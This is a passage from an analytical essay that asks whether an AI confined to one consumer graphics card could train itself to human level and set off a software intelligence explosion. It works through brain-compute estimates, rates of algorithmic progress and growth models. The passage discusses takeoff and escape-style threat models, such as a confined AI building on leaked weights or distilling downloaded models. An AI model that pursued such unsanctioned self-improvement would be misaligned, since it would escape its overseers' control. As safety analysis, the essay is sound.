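In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the estimate to 100 GB or less, after a reader, Gunnar Zarncke, reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. One was Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 or more books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone might take 3 GB when well compressed, and perhaps substantially more. Peek had also memorised phone books, which are much harder to compress.

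Byrnes added that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence builds up for one of them. That takes capacity even if the useful knowledge is small. He thought this mattered mainly for learning and a mind that had finished learning would seldom need the extra capacity, so he kept his estimates of 75% and 85%.

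Although those numbers didn't change, the correction matters for the hardware. A mind of 10 GB fits easily on an RTX 4090, which could read all of it 100 times a second. A mind of 100 GB doesn't fit on any gaming card. It would fit on a 128 GB Mac, and the M5 Max version could read all of it about six times a second. Byrnes gave a partial answer in his original post. People often need a reminder before they remember something, which suggests that the brain doesn't search its whole memory with each thought. If most knowledge isn't in use at any given moment, a computer could keep it in slower storage, as DwarfStar does when it leaves some of a model's experts on the drive.

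### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, accepts 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second as a good estimate. But he objected in the comments on Byrnes's post that a graphics card can't use its FLOP/s on that sort of work.

Graphics cards reach their full speed only when they multiply large, full grids of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, so a grid that represents the brain would be mostly zeros, which the card would still process. Cannell estimated that the grid would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses. At 100 updates per second, processing the grid would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

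Cannell considered memory bandwidth an even tighter limit. A card running one mind can use each number it fetches from memory only once before it needs the next. That takes about one byte of bandwidth per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second for the whole brain, and an RTX 4090 provides 10¹². Matching the brain's speed would therefore take about 100 cards. He thought training a human-level mind would require about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory needed. This is consistent with storing one byte per synapse, which would take 100 terabytes, or 1,250 data-centre cards with 80 GB each.

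Handling many requests at once, the usual way around the bandwidth limit, wouldn't help a home computer here. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI*, a LessWrong post, gives figures of 16 to 64 requests sharing each read of a parameter, or perhaps 2,500 on a specialised chip. A cluster that can hold one brain-sized mind could run many copies of it at little extra cost, but a home computer with barely enough memory for one copy couldn't.

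Byrnes answered that nobody needs to store the brain synapse by synapse if the useful information is a thousand times smaller. Cannell replied that a compressed network has to use all its parameters for every step, while a larger, sparser one can use only a few. On this view, compressing the brain into 10 GB would greatly increase the arithmetic it needs.

They tested this against GPT-3. Byrnes estimated that running it forwards and backwards once, which he compared to thinking one thought, takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. GPT-3, the compact system, would then need a tenth as much arithmetic as the brain, the opposite of what Cannell's argument implies. Cannell put the GPT-3 figure closer to 8 × 10¹¹ and considered the two equal within the uncertainty. He also pointed out that a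 person learns language from perhaps 100 times less data than GPT-3.

This comparison works only if GPT-3 and the brain's language areas do roughly the same job. Another commenter thought Byrnes was assuming his conclusion by supposing that a language model from 2022 already held everything human-level language requires. Later models have made the compression part of Byrnes's argument more plausible, since some that fit on one gaming card easily outscore the far larger GPT-4 on hard science questions. But those scores measure knowledge and exam-style reasoning. Byrnes thought people are better than AI at figuring out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, and multiple-choice scores provide little evidence of how much memory that takes.

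Carlsmith doesn't settle the dispute, because he assumed that memory and bandwidth were sufficient and warned readers not to draw conclusions about particular computers from his FLOP/s figures alone. He mentioned a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much storage, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step.

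If Cannell is right about memory, no consumer computer could run a direct copy of the brain, but one might still run a human-level AI that works differently. An RTX 5090 running a 40-billion-parameter model at 83 tokens per second does less than 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Such models already answer questions that most people can't.

### From a 1982 chip to a supercomputer

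Some people think human-level intelligence needs far less computation than a gaming card provides. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably write a program for a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, that would have human-equivalent intelligence and run at human speed. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to come close.

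Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim, and described a simple objection to the 286. Video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames per second contains about 9 million pixels per second. Common versions of the chip ran at only about 10 million cycles per second, so a program that spent even a few cycles on each pixel couldn't keep up. A mind without vision would avoid this problem but would still have to fit in memory. The 286 can address at most 16 MB, about 600 times less than Byrnes's original estimate for a person's knowledge and 6,000 times less than his corrected one. He doubted that a processor that slow could make up for the missing memory by recomputing what it couldn't store. The memory objection also applies to home computers in 1995, which were much faster but typically had no more than 16 MB.

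Chess gives some support to the general idea. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed in 2018 that a program can play chess much better than any person with far less computation than an insect's brain performs. Byrnes estimated that a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that something only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would outcompete human scientists. But chess, unlike science, has fixed rules and complete information, and Christiano said only that we don't know how much better suited human brains are to science than to chess.

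Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expect the requirement to be much higher. When Byrnes wrote his post, the median forecast among 108 of them was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after the first one is demonstrated. The median on Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019) was 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 126 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast ran from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹, which implies a less than 25% chance that an RTX 5090 would be fast enough.

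Byrnes considered the earlier median at least 3,000 times too high. He suspected that the forecasters were imagining existing language models scaled up, with no important new ideas. He also noted that the Metaculus question sets a much lower standard than his own, and that such a model might meet it by brute force. The forecasts vary widely, and 126 guesses about an unbuilt system aren't strong evidence against a specific argument, but they are some reason to be cautious about a figure of 75%.

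### Training a mind from nothing

A computer that can run a human-level mind may still not be powerful enough to train one. Byrnes compared the computation needed for training with the computation needed for a year of use. It takes about 20 years to turn a newborn into a competent engineer, so a person's "training" uses about 20 times as much computation as a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that the ratio might be "several hundred million" for AI, which Byrnes took to be an extrapolation from language models.

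These numbers differ by a factor of more than ten million. Karnofsky's figure is for future systems, and the ratio for today's models is lower. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as writing, so training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much arithmetic as writing 30 trillion. At the 39 tokens per second that Sanfilippo measured on his laptop, writing 30 trillion tokens would take about 24,000 years.

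If a mind needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, then 20 years of experience comes to:

10¹⁴ × 20 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 1/300 of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. A card that ran the mind at human speed would need 20 years. The table shows the results if running the mind takes other amounts of computation, assuming an RTX 5090 working at 40% of its full speed, which gives 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per year.

| Cost of running the mind (FLOP/s) | 20 years of experience (FLOP) | Years on one RTX 5090 |
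|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 2.4 |
| 10¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10²² | 24 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 240 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 |

If the ratio were 300 million instead of 20, the same human-speed card would need 300 million years. Whether one home computer could train a human-level mind from scratch depends almost entirely on whether the mind learns more like a child or a language model.

One reply is that the machine could start from a downloaded model. Byrnes expected that even if only a few large organisations could train a human-level mind, its parameters would eventually leak, and others could then fine-tune it. Until such a leak happens, a confined computer would have to get from today's open-weight models to human level by itself.

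The other reply is that better learning rules may exist, since children evidently learn from far less data than language models do. Not every possible explanation for this difference would help a home computer. Children choose what to look at and ask about, which in theory could make learning efficient enough to account for the whole gap. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that children's actual choices of what to learn about aren't very impressive. It also argues that rich sensory experience is an unlikely explanation, because people who are blind or deaf often reason normally.

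Cannell attributes much of the difference to size. A larger network can learn more from each example, though it uses more computation per example, and the brain is a very large network. He estimated that a person's language areas use between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP as they learn, compared with 3 × 10²³ for training GPT-3. If size is what makes people such efficient learners, a computer with little memory can't easily match their efficiency. Byrnes thinks size explains only part of the difference and that the brain also uses different learning methods from language models.

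The 20-year figure also leaves out evolution, which produced the learning rules that a newborn starts with. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so these rules can't take up much space, but finding them may have taken an enormous amount of trial and error. Byrnes believes a small team of programmers could work them out with some experimentation. But a single full-length experiment at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take 24 years on one graphics card, so nearly all the experiments would have to use much smaller networks.

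## How much better AI software could become

An RTX 5090 would need software 190,000 times more efficient to match Grok 4 after one year of training instead of 190,000 years. Premise 2 of the "yes" case is that software far better than today's exists, so it matters whether gains that large are possible.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of ability. In 2019 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's recent nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre processors, which costs $73. An H100 does nearly five times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an RTX 5090 gaming card, so a single card could do the same training in about five days.

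As a rough sanity check, Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guessed how this 600-fold saving might break down: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that makes better use of the hardware, and 8 from better training data. The last three factors are software gains, which multiply to 100 over seven years, or slightly less than a doubling every year.

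### How fast software has improved

The best-known estimate is that efficiency roughly triples each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from standard collections. It found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000 times over the period. This covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

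In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that AI software improves by a factor of 6 each year, using benchmark scores instead of text prediction. These scores also reflect some post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. The estimate is very uncertain. Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece that compares the available figures, gives a range of 2 to 50 times a year across families of models.

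In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, measured what he calls catch-up progress. This is how quickly the training computation needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. For each of a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low training computation. The median rate was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

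The rates for single levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and a commenter thought this spread showed the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number. Overall, he expected a rate of 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

The time each rate would take to close the gap of 190,000 times is:

years = log(190,000) ÷ log(gain per year)

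| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 11 |
| Epoch, December 2025 | Benchmark scores | 6× | 7 |
| Scher, median | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 4 |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 60× | 3 |

Part of this gap has already closed, since Qwen3-235B came close to Grok 4's score with far less computation.

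All these rates could be badly wrong. The 3-times estimate assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this bias could mean the true growth rate is as much as nine times slower. Epoch's piece calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Why a lone machine cannot count on these rates

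Even if one of these rates is right, it describes what a whole industry achieved with a growing supply of hardware. The computation used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and researchers also needed computers for their experiments. A confined machine's hardware would stay the same.

Catch-up progress also depends on somebody having built a larger model first. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took 3% of the computation to train, but its training relied on BERT's outputs. An AI on a home computer could distil a downloaded model in the same way. The distilled model would need less computation to run, but distillation wouldn't by itself produce abilities that the downloaded model lacks.

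Even an efficient training run in a data centre is enormous by home standards. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes how DeepSeek worked with restricted hardware. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with 30.8 million on a more powerful chip for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The DeepSeek-V3 run would take 318 years on a single processor of the kind DeepSeek used.

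A further problem is that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared three designs:

- an LSTM, the standard type of language network before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward
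- an early-style Transformer, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones
- a modern Transformer with later refinements

The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. In one set of experiments, the researchers changed one component of a Transformer at a time and measured how much computation it took to reach the same accuracy. Most changes improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together with the gain from replacing the LSTM, they would have given a 21.7-fold improvement, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

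In another set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at several sizes. With more computation, the early and modern Transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the refinements helped about equally at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023.

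| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between parameters and training data | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction to an influential rule for dividing additional training compute between more parameters and more text. The original rule put too much of the compute into parameters.

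Gundlach and colleagues estimated total algorithmic progress at perhaps only 20 times for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. They compared this with a hardware improvement of about 32 times over ten years under Moore's law, the historical trend for chips. For small enough training runs, a decade of better chips may therefore have helped more than a decade of better algorithms.

These numbers come from a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 goes about five orders of magnitude beyond them, and a small error in the slope would change it greatly. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might also shrink the gap. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training data, which Epoch's piece suggests are responsible for much of recent progress. If so, a home computer might benefit from better data even without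 more computation, although it would have to download that data or make it.

### Using an algorithm and finding one

An RTX 5090 training one model for a whole year could do 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the amount in the table. That would be enough to get most of the benefit of an algorithm somebody else had already found, but it would leave no time to search for new ones.

A machine that tests many ideas has to keep each experiment small. A four-hour experiment on the card uses about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines past progress at this size in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency grew 155-fold with computation fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold with the historical growth in computation.

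That slows the pace from a doubling every 7 months to one every 13 months. At the slower pace, closing a 190,000-fold gap would take about 19 years. It may take longer, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers. Byrnes estimated that learning algorithms have improved less than 10 times since then, or about 30% a year, leaving aside better data and some other kinds of progress. At 30% a year, closing the gap would take 46 years.

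Small experiments can still reveal a large improvement. The Transformer was several times better than the LSTM in tests of 10¹⁷ FLOP or less, and an RTX 5090 could run such a test in 20 minutes. If an AI on a home computer had come up with the Transformer, it could have confirmed that the design was better.

A single consumer computer would have had much more trouble finding the 2022 correction. The rule it replaced worked well on small models, so the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large. Byrnes noted that finding it also took a series of massive training runs. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small sizes and better at large sizes, so a machine that only runs small tests would reject them. That would matter little if the machine never trained a large model.

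*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an earlier Epoch article, argued that the biggest advances had needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the three largest advances it identified had all begun at tiny scale. Later versions of those advances may have relied on bigger experiments, but the commenter thought small ones with careful extrapolation might have been enough. The history of the Transformer supports this objection, though researchers had far more ideas to try than the few now remembered.

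Forethought also suggests that dependence on scale could make future progress faster. If larger computers make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, an AI with a very large data centre might find many improvements that nobody could have used before. An AI on a gaming card wouldn't get that benefit, because it would have to keep searching among algorithms that work at that smaller scale, where many people have already looked.

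### How much room is left

Past rates don't show where improvement must stop. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a 2025 research note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that software could still improve by about 13 orders of magnitude. They described the note as rough and said they had less confidence in it than usual.

They start with the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP of learning that a person does in a lifetime, which is what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do in about 30 years. They then guessed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were as useful to GPT-6 as to a brain, human learning would be 100,000 times more efficient.

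Davidson and colleagues thought software could also do better than the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and their learning material could be much better. Evolution found the brain's methods by blind search and had to build them from living cells. Davidson estimated that removing such handicaps would add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude:

5 + (4 to 12) = 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13

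More than half of the 13 therefore comes from a judgement about how far software could surpass the brain, and there is no working example to measure. The first five are better supported but depend on the brain estimate. With Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 20 years of learning, they would become about six.

Training a model with 10²⁹ FLOP would take an RTX 5090 about 38 million years. For the card to do it in one year, AI software would need to become 7.6 orders of magnitude more efficient, which is less than the low end of the range. If Davidson and colleagues are right, and the gains are available at any size, software could improve enough for one gaming card to train a model as good as their imagined GPT-6 from scratch.

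But the second condition is doubtful. A gain of 13 orders of magnitude would reduce 10²⁹ FLOP to 10¹⁶, which the card could perform in two minutes. With today's training methods, a model with 10 billion parameters could process only about 170,000 tokens in that time, roughly one long novel. It is hard to believe that any program could learn most of what people know from so little text. A future algorithm might outperform today's enormously on a large computer but only modestly on a small one, as the Transformer outperformed the LSTM.

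Physics also limits computing, but today's chips are far below those limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into energy for computing, could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A more practical limit is the minimum energy for erasing a bit, called Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues calculated that it allows ordinary chips about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, so a computer using an RTX 5090's 575 watts could reach about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s, compared with the card's actual 2.1 × 10¹⁴. Better chips could get closer to these limits, but software can't redesign the chip it is running on. An AI confined to one machine will be held back by that machine's processing speed and memory long before it gets near them.

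### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered algorithm

The rates and limits above mostly concern improvements to familiar methods. Byrnes thinks the important improvement will be a different kind of algorithm that needs very little computation. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how such an algorithm could lead from an obscure research project to superintelligence within two years, without a large data centre.

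His argument begins with the claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence in the sense he cares about. His example is founding a company and building it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. People can do this, and he doesn't expect language models to manage it however much their makers improve them. He states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay.

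Byrnes then argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, although evolution couldn't have prepared it for any of them. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

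Byrnes expects this algorithm to need very little computation. Different algorithms can need very different amounts, so he thinks we can infer little about this one from the computation used to train language models. Citing his earlier estimate for the brain, he guesses that one consumer gaming card would be enough both to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it.

He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. OpenAI probably did most of GPT-4's training that year, so his estimate implies about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or eight years on an RTX 5090. Elsewhere in the essay he suggests that training on one consumer card might take "many months", which would require another large cut in computation. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which is as much arithmetic as an RTX 5090 would do in nearly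 two years.

Finally, Byrnes argues that little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, whereas he says *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

His reason is that language models get a head start by imitating human writing, so they become useful early. He expects the new kind of AI to learn mostly by working things out, as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. It would have to build its own understanding before it could do anything that language models can't. By then, he thinks, the hard part would be over and a little more work would take it past human level. He also expects researchers to quickly find useful tricks in about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

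If Byrnes is right, software that satisfies premises 1 and 2 is possible. But he expects human researchers to discover it, probably in 5 to 25 years. His scenario doesn't require an AI to find the algorithm on its own, and he says takeoff would be very fast even without recursive self-improvement. His scenario therefore gives much less support to premise 3.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that even a completely new kind of AI would start out weak and inefficient, and would probably work first on a huge computer. He expected that a much larger cluster could train an AI that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

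Greenblatt didn't think a simple core would mean quick progress. He said a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them took many years of research. He suggested that an early version of the new AI might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take a long time.

He also disputed the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that AlphaZero needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled Go player's level to a strongly superhuman one, gaining 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase. For AI systems that match top humans, he expected only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same gain of about 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more computation. On a confined machine, all of that gain would have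 to come from better software.

Byrnes replied that he had never denied that weak versions would come first. He claimed that they would look unimpressive until the work was almost finished, because an AI missing an essential part wouldn't do anything that language models couldn't already do. Greenblatt had suggested that researchers could smooth the path by combining the new algorithm with imitation of human text. Byrnes thought this would make the AI worse at learning, just as a person who automatically repeats what others say has less reason to notice when she doesn't understand it.

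Another commenter thought such an all-or-nothing algorithm was unlikely because evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful. The brain may therefore depend on, say, 20 separate innovations, and researchers who found a few of them would have a weak or expensive AI and a lot of work still to do. Byrnes's answer about unimpressive early versions applies here too, but it assumes that the last few innovations are easy to find once the others are in place, and nobody can check this without knowing what the innovations are.

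A commenter pointed out that several quite different designs proposed to replace the Transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as it does but not much better. This could mean that learning from text has a bottleneck that no clever design can remove. But all of these designs learn by predicting text, so the comparison is weaker evidence about an algorithm that learns in some other way.

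Byrnes later argued that the history of language models supports his view. If learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the Transformer, then researchers who find a good method seem to get close to its limit quickly, and they might do the same with a new one. But this also means that today's learning algorithms may have little room left to improve, so a singularity on a home computer would depend almost entirely on finding a fundamentally different method.

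### If the brain is already efficient

Cannell's objection applies to any algorithm that works like a brain. He has argued elsewhere that the brain is already close to the best that physics allows for its energy and size. If so, an engineer can't expect to get the same intelligence from a tiny fraction of the computation, and much of the room for improvement over the brain that Davidson and colleagues see may not exist.

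This alone doesn't refute Byrnes, because his argument only requires software as efficient as the brain. The disagreement is over whether a graphics card can do the brain's kind of work. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that computers already beat people in many areas without being more efficient than brains. Another, who mostly agrees with Cannell, replied that understanding a three-dimensional world takes a very large network with many long-distance connections, which a card or two can't provide. On this view, computers' success at Go is weak evidence that a card can do the brain's work, because playing on a small flat board doesn't require such a network.

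Byrnes argues that the brain is not near a limit and that there is "plenty of room at the top". An AI could have more neurons than a person, run faster, care more about ideas than about status, and have more of whatever separates geniuses from other people. It could also make copies of itself and merge what they learn.

Most of these advantages need more hardware. If one mind uses all of a gaming card's memory and computing power, it can't add neurons, speed up or run a second copy. It could still be more curious and better motivated than most people, and it might have some of what made von Neumann exceptional. To improve further, it would have to become smaller or faster without becoming less intelligent, which would probably be very difficult if Cannell is right.

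## Whether self-improvement speeds up when hardware is fixed

An AI that works out how to do the same thinking with half the computation can think twice as fast on the same machine, or run a second copy of itself. Its next improvement may then come sooner. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so the next one may also take more work. Premise 3 holds only if the added speed outweighs the added difficulty, round after round, on fixed hardware.

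*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a better program can be used for further research immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

### A model of the loop

Economists who study innovation describe this race with a simple equation:

g = k · L^λ · A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency. It starts at 1, and at 10 the software does the same work with a tenth of the computation.
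- g is the yearly growth rate of A.
- L is the number of AI researchers the hardware can run. If it can run L0 at the start, it can run L = A·L0 later.
- λ is how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.5 it takes four times as many to do that, and at 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
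- β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same researchers progress half as fast once efficiency has quadrupled.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Replacing L with A·L0 gives:

g = g0 · A^(λ−β), where g0 = k · L0^λ is the growth rate at the start

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, growth stays at g0 forever, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The initial number of researchers doesn't affect which of these happens.

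With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.417, each doubling of efficiency takes about 94% as long as the one before. Ever shorter doublings add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite at a definite time:

T = 1 / ((λ − β) · g0)

No real program becomes infinitely efficient, so T is only roughly when growth would reach a limit that the model ignores. If β were 0.6 instead, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, and there would be no such date.

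A lot therefore depends on the ratio λ/β. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the evidence favours a ratio above 1, which means feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

### One researcher or 100,000

In a hypothetical case with a ratio of 1.2, a laboratory runs 100,000 AI researchers on its hardware and doubles its software efficiency every 0.6 years. This is close to the tripling per year that Ho and colleagues measured for the whole industry. A home computer has the same software but can run only one researcher.

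For λ = 0.5, β is 0.417, a difference of 0.083. The laboratory's starting growth rate is 0.693 ÷ 0.6, or 1.16 per year, so T is about 10 years. The home computer has 100,000 times fewer researchers, so its starting growth rate is 100,000^0.5, or 316, times lower, and its T is about 3,300 years.

| λ | β | Laboratory's T | Home computer's first doubling | Home computer's T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 26 years | about 6 years | 260 years |
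| 0.5 | 0.417 | 10 years | about 190 years | 3,300 years |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 6.5 years | about 6,000 years | 65,000 years |

Progress accelerates on both machines, but it starts so slowly on the home computer that the acceleration hardly matters. With λ = 0.5, the home computer would still need about 1,100 years even at a higher ratio of 2. Forethought's suggested ceiling of 13 orders of magnitude also makes little difference, since in the 3,300-year case the machine would take about 3,000 years to reach it.

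A low λ helps a lone machine because the laboratory then gains little from its other 99,999 researchers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a reason to expect a low λ for the most original work. It argues that new insights have to come one after another, so a faster AI helps but more copies of it don't. A home computer could then use its efficiency gains to think faster. Suppose extra copies help only with λ = 0.2, so the laboratory starts just ten times faster, while extra speed helps with λ = 0.5. If β is still 0.417, the home computer's T falls to about 100 years. The laboratory could also choose speed over copies, so it would still finish long before the home computer.

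These figures illustrate how the model behaves and aren't forecasts. The model assumes premise 1, that the home computer has a human-level researcher at the start. It also assumes that nobody else's discoveries reach the machine, though in practice its owner could download them.

The model also represents efficiency as a single number, although some improvements take effect later than others. Faster code helps the AI immediately, but a better training method helps only after the AI has trained a new network, which may take its only processor months. The model doesn't distinguish one smarter researcher from several ordinary ones, and it leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

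### Working as an accountant

Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 essay, reached a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. It estimated that about 30,000 people were working on the science of intelligence and assumed that together they improved it as fast as Moore's law improved chips. One person's share of that improvement is 0.002% a year, so a human-level AI working alone would take about 35,000 years to double its ability.

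Dividing the growth equally among the researchers assumes λ = 1, the worst case for a lone worker. If λ = 0.5, the same figures give growth of 0.35% a year, a doubling time of about 200 years.

The essay advised such an AI to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. The AI could not expect to outgrow the market and then switch to self-improvement, because chip makers would also be improving with the help of other AIs. Buying would therefore always be the better choice. The essay concluded that any AI that tried to improve by itself would fall ever further behind, even if it put all its resources into improving itself, and even if the job needed only 1% as many researchers as the essay had estimated.

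An AI confined to one computer can't use its earnings to buy a second processor. The argument still applies to software, which its owner can download.

One argument in the essay is now weaker. It was that AI probably would not be especially good at programming, because if the work were easy to automate, programmers would already have had tools that made them drastically more productive. Programmers now have much better tools, but every laboratory has them too, so a lone AI gains no advantage from them.

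The essay also considered an optimistic case in which all 30,000 researchers resign and spend their salaries on running AI replacements. Within a decade, the AIs grow to the equivalent of 5 billion people, with hardware and software contributing equally. Without the hardware growth, the same calculation gives about a 400-fold gain, which still depends on 30,000 AIs doing the research.

### When experiments hold up the thinking

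However clever a researcher is, experiments take computing power. Tom Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a formula that economists call the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, and L is the amount of thinking that goes into research. α is the relative importance of compute, which Davidson set at 0.5, and ρ measures how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes √(KL), and more thinking always speeds progress up. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, which leaves only the compute term. The pace then cannot exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) × K, even with unlimited thinking.

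| ρ | Maximum pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no maximum |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing, which limits progress to about 6 times today's pace. Davidson thought the true value for AI research was probably between −0.2 and 0.

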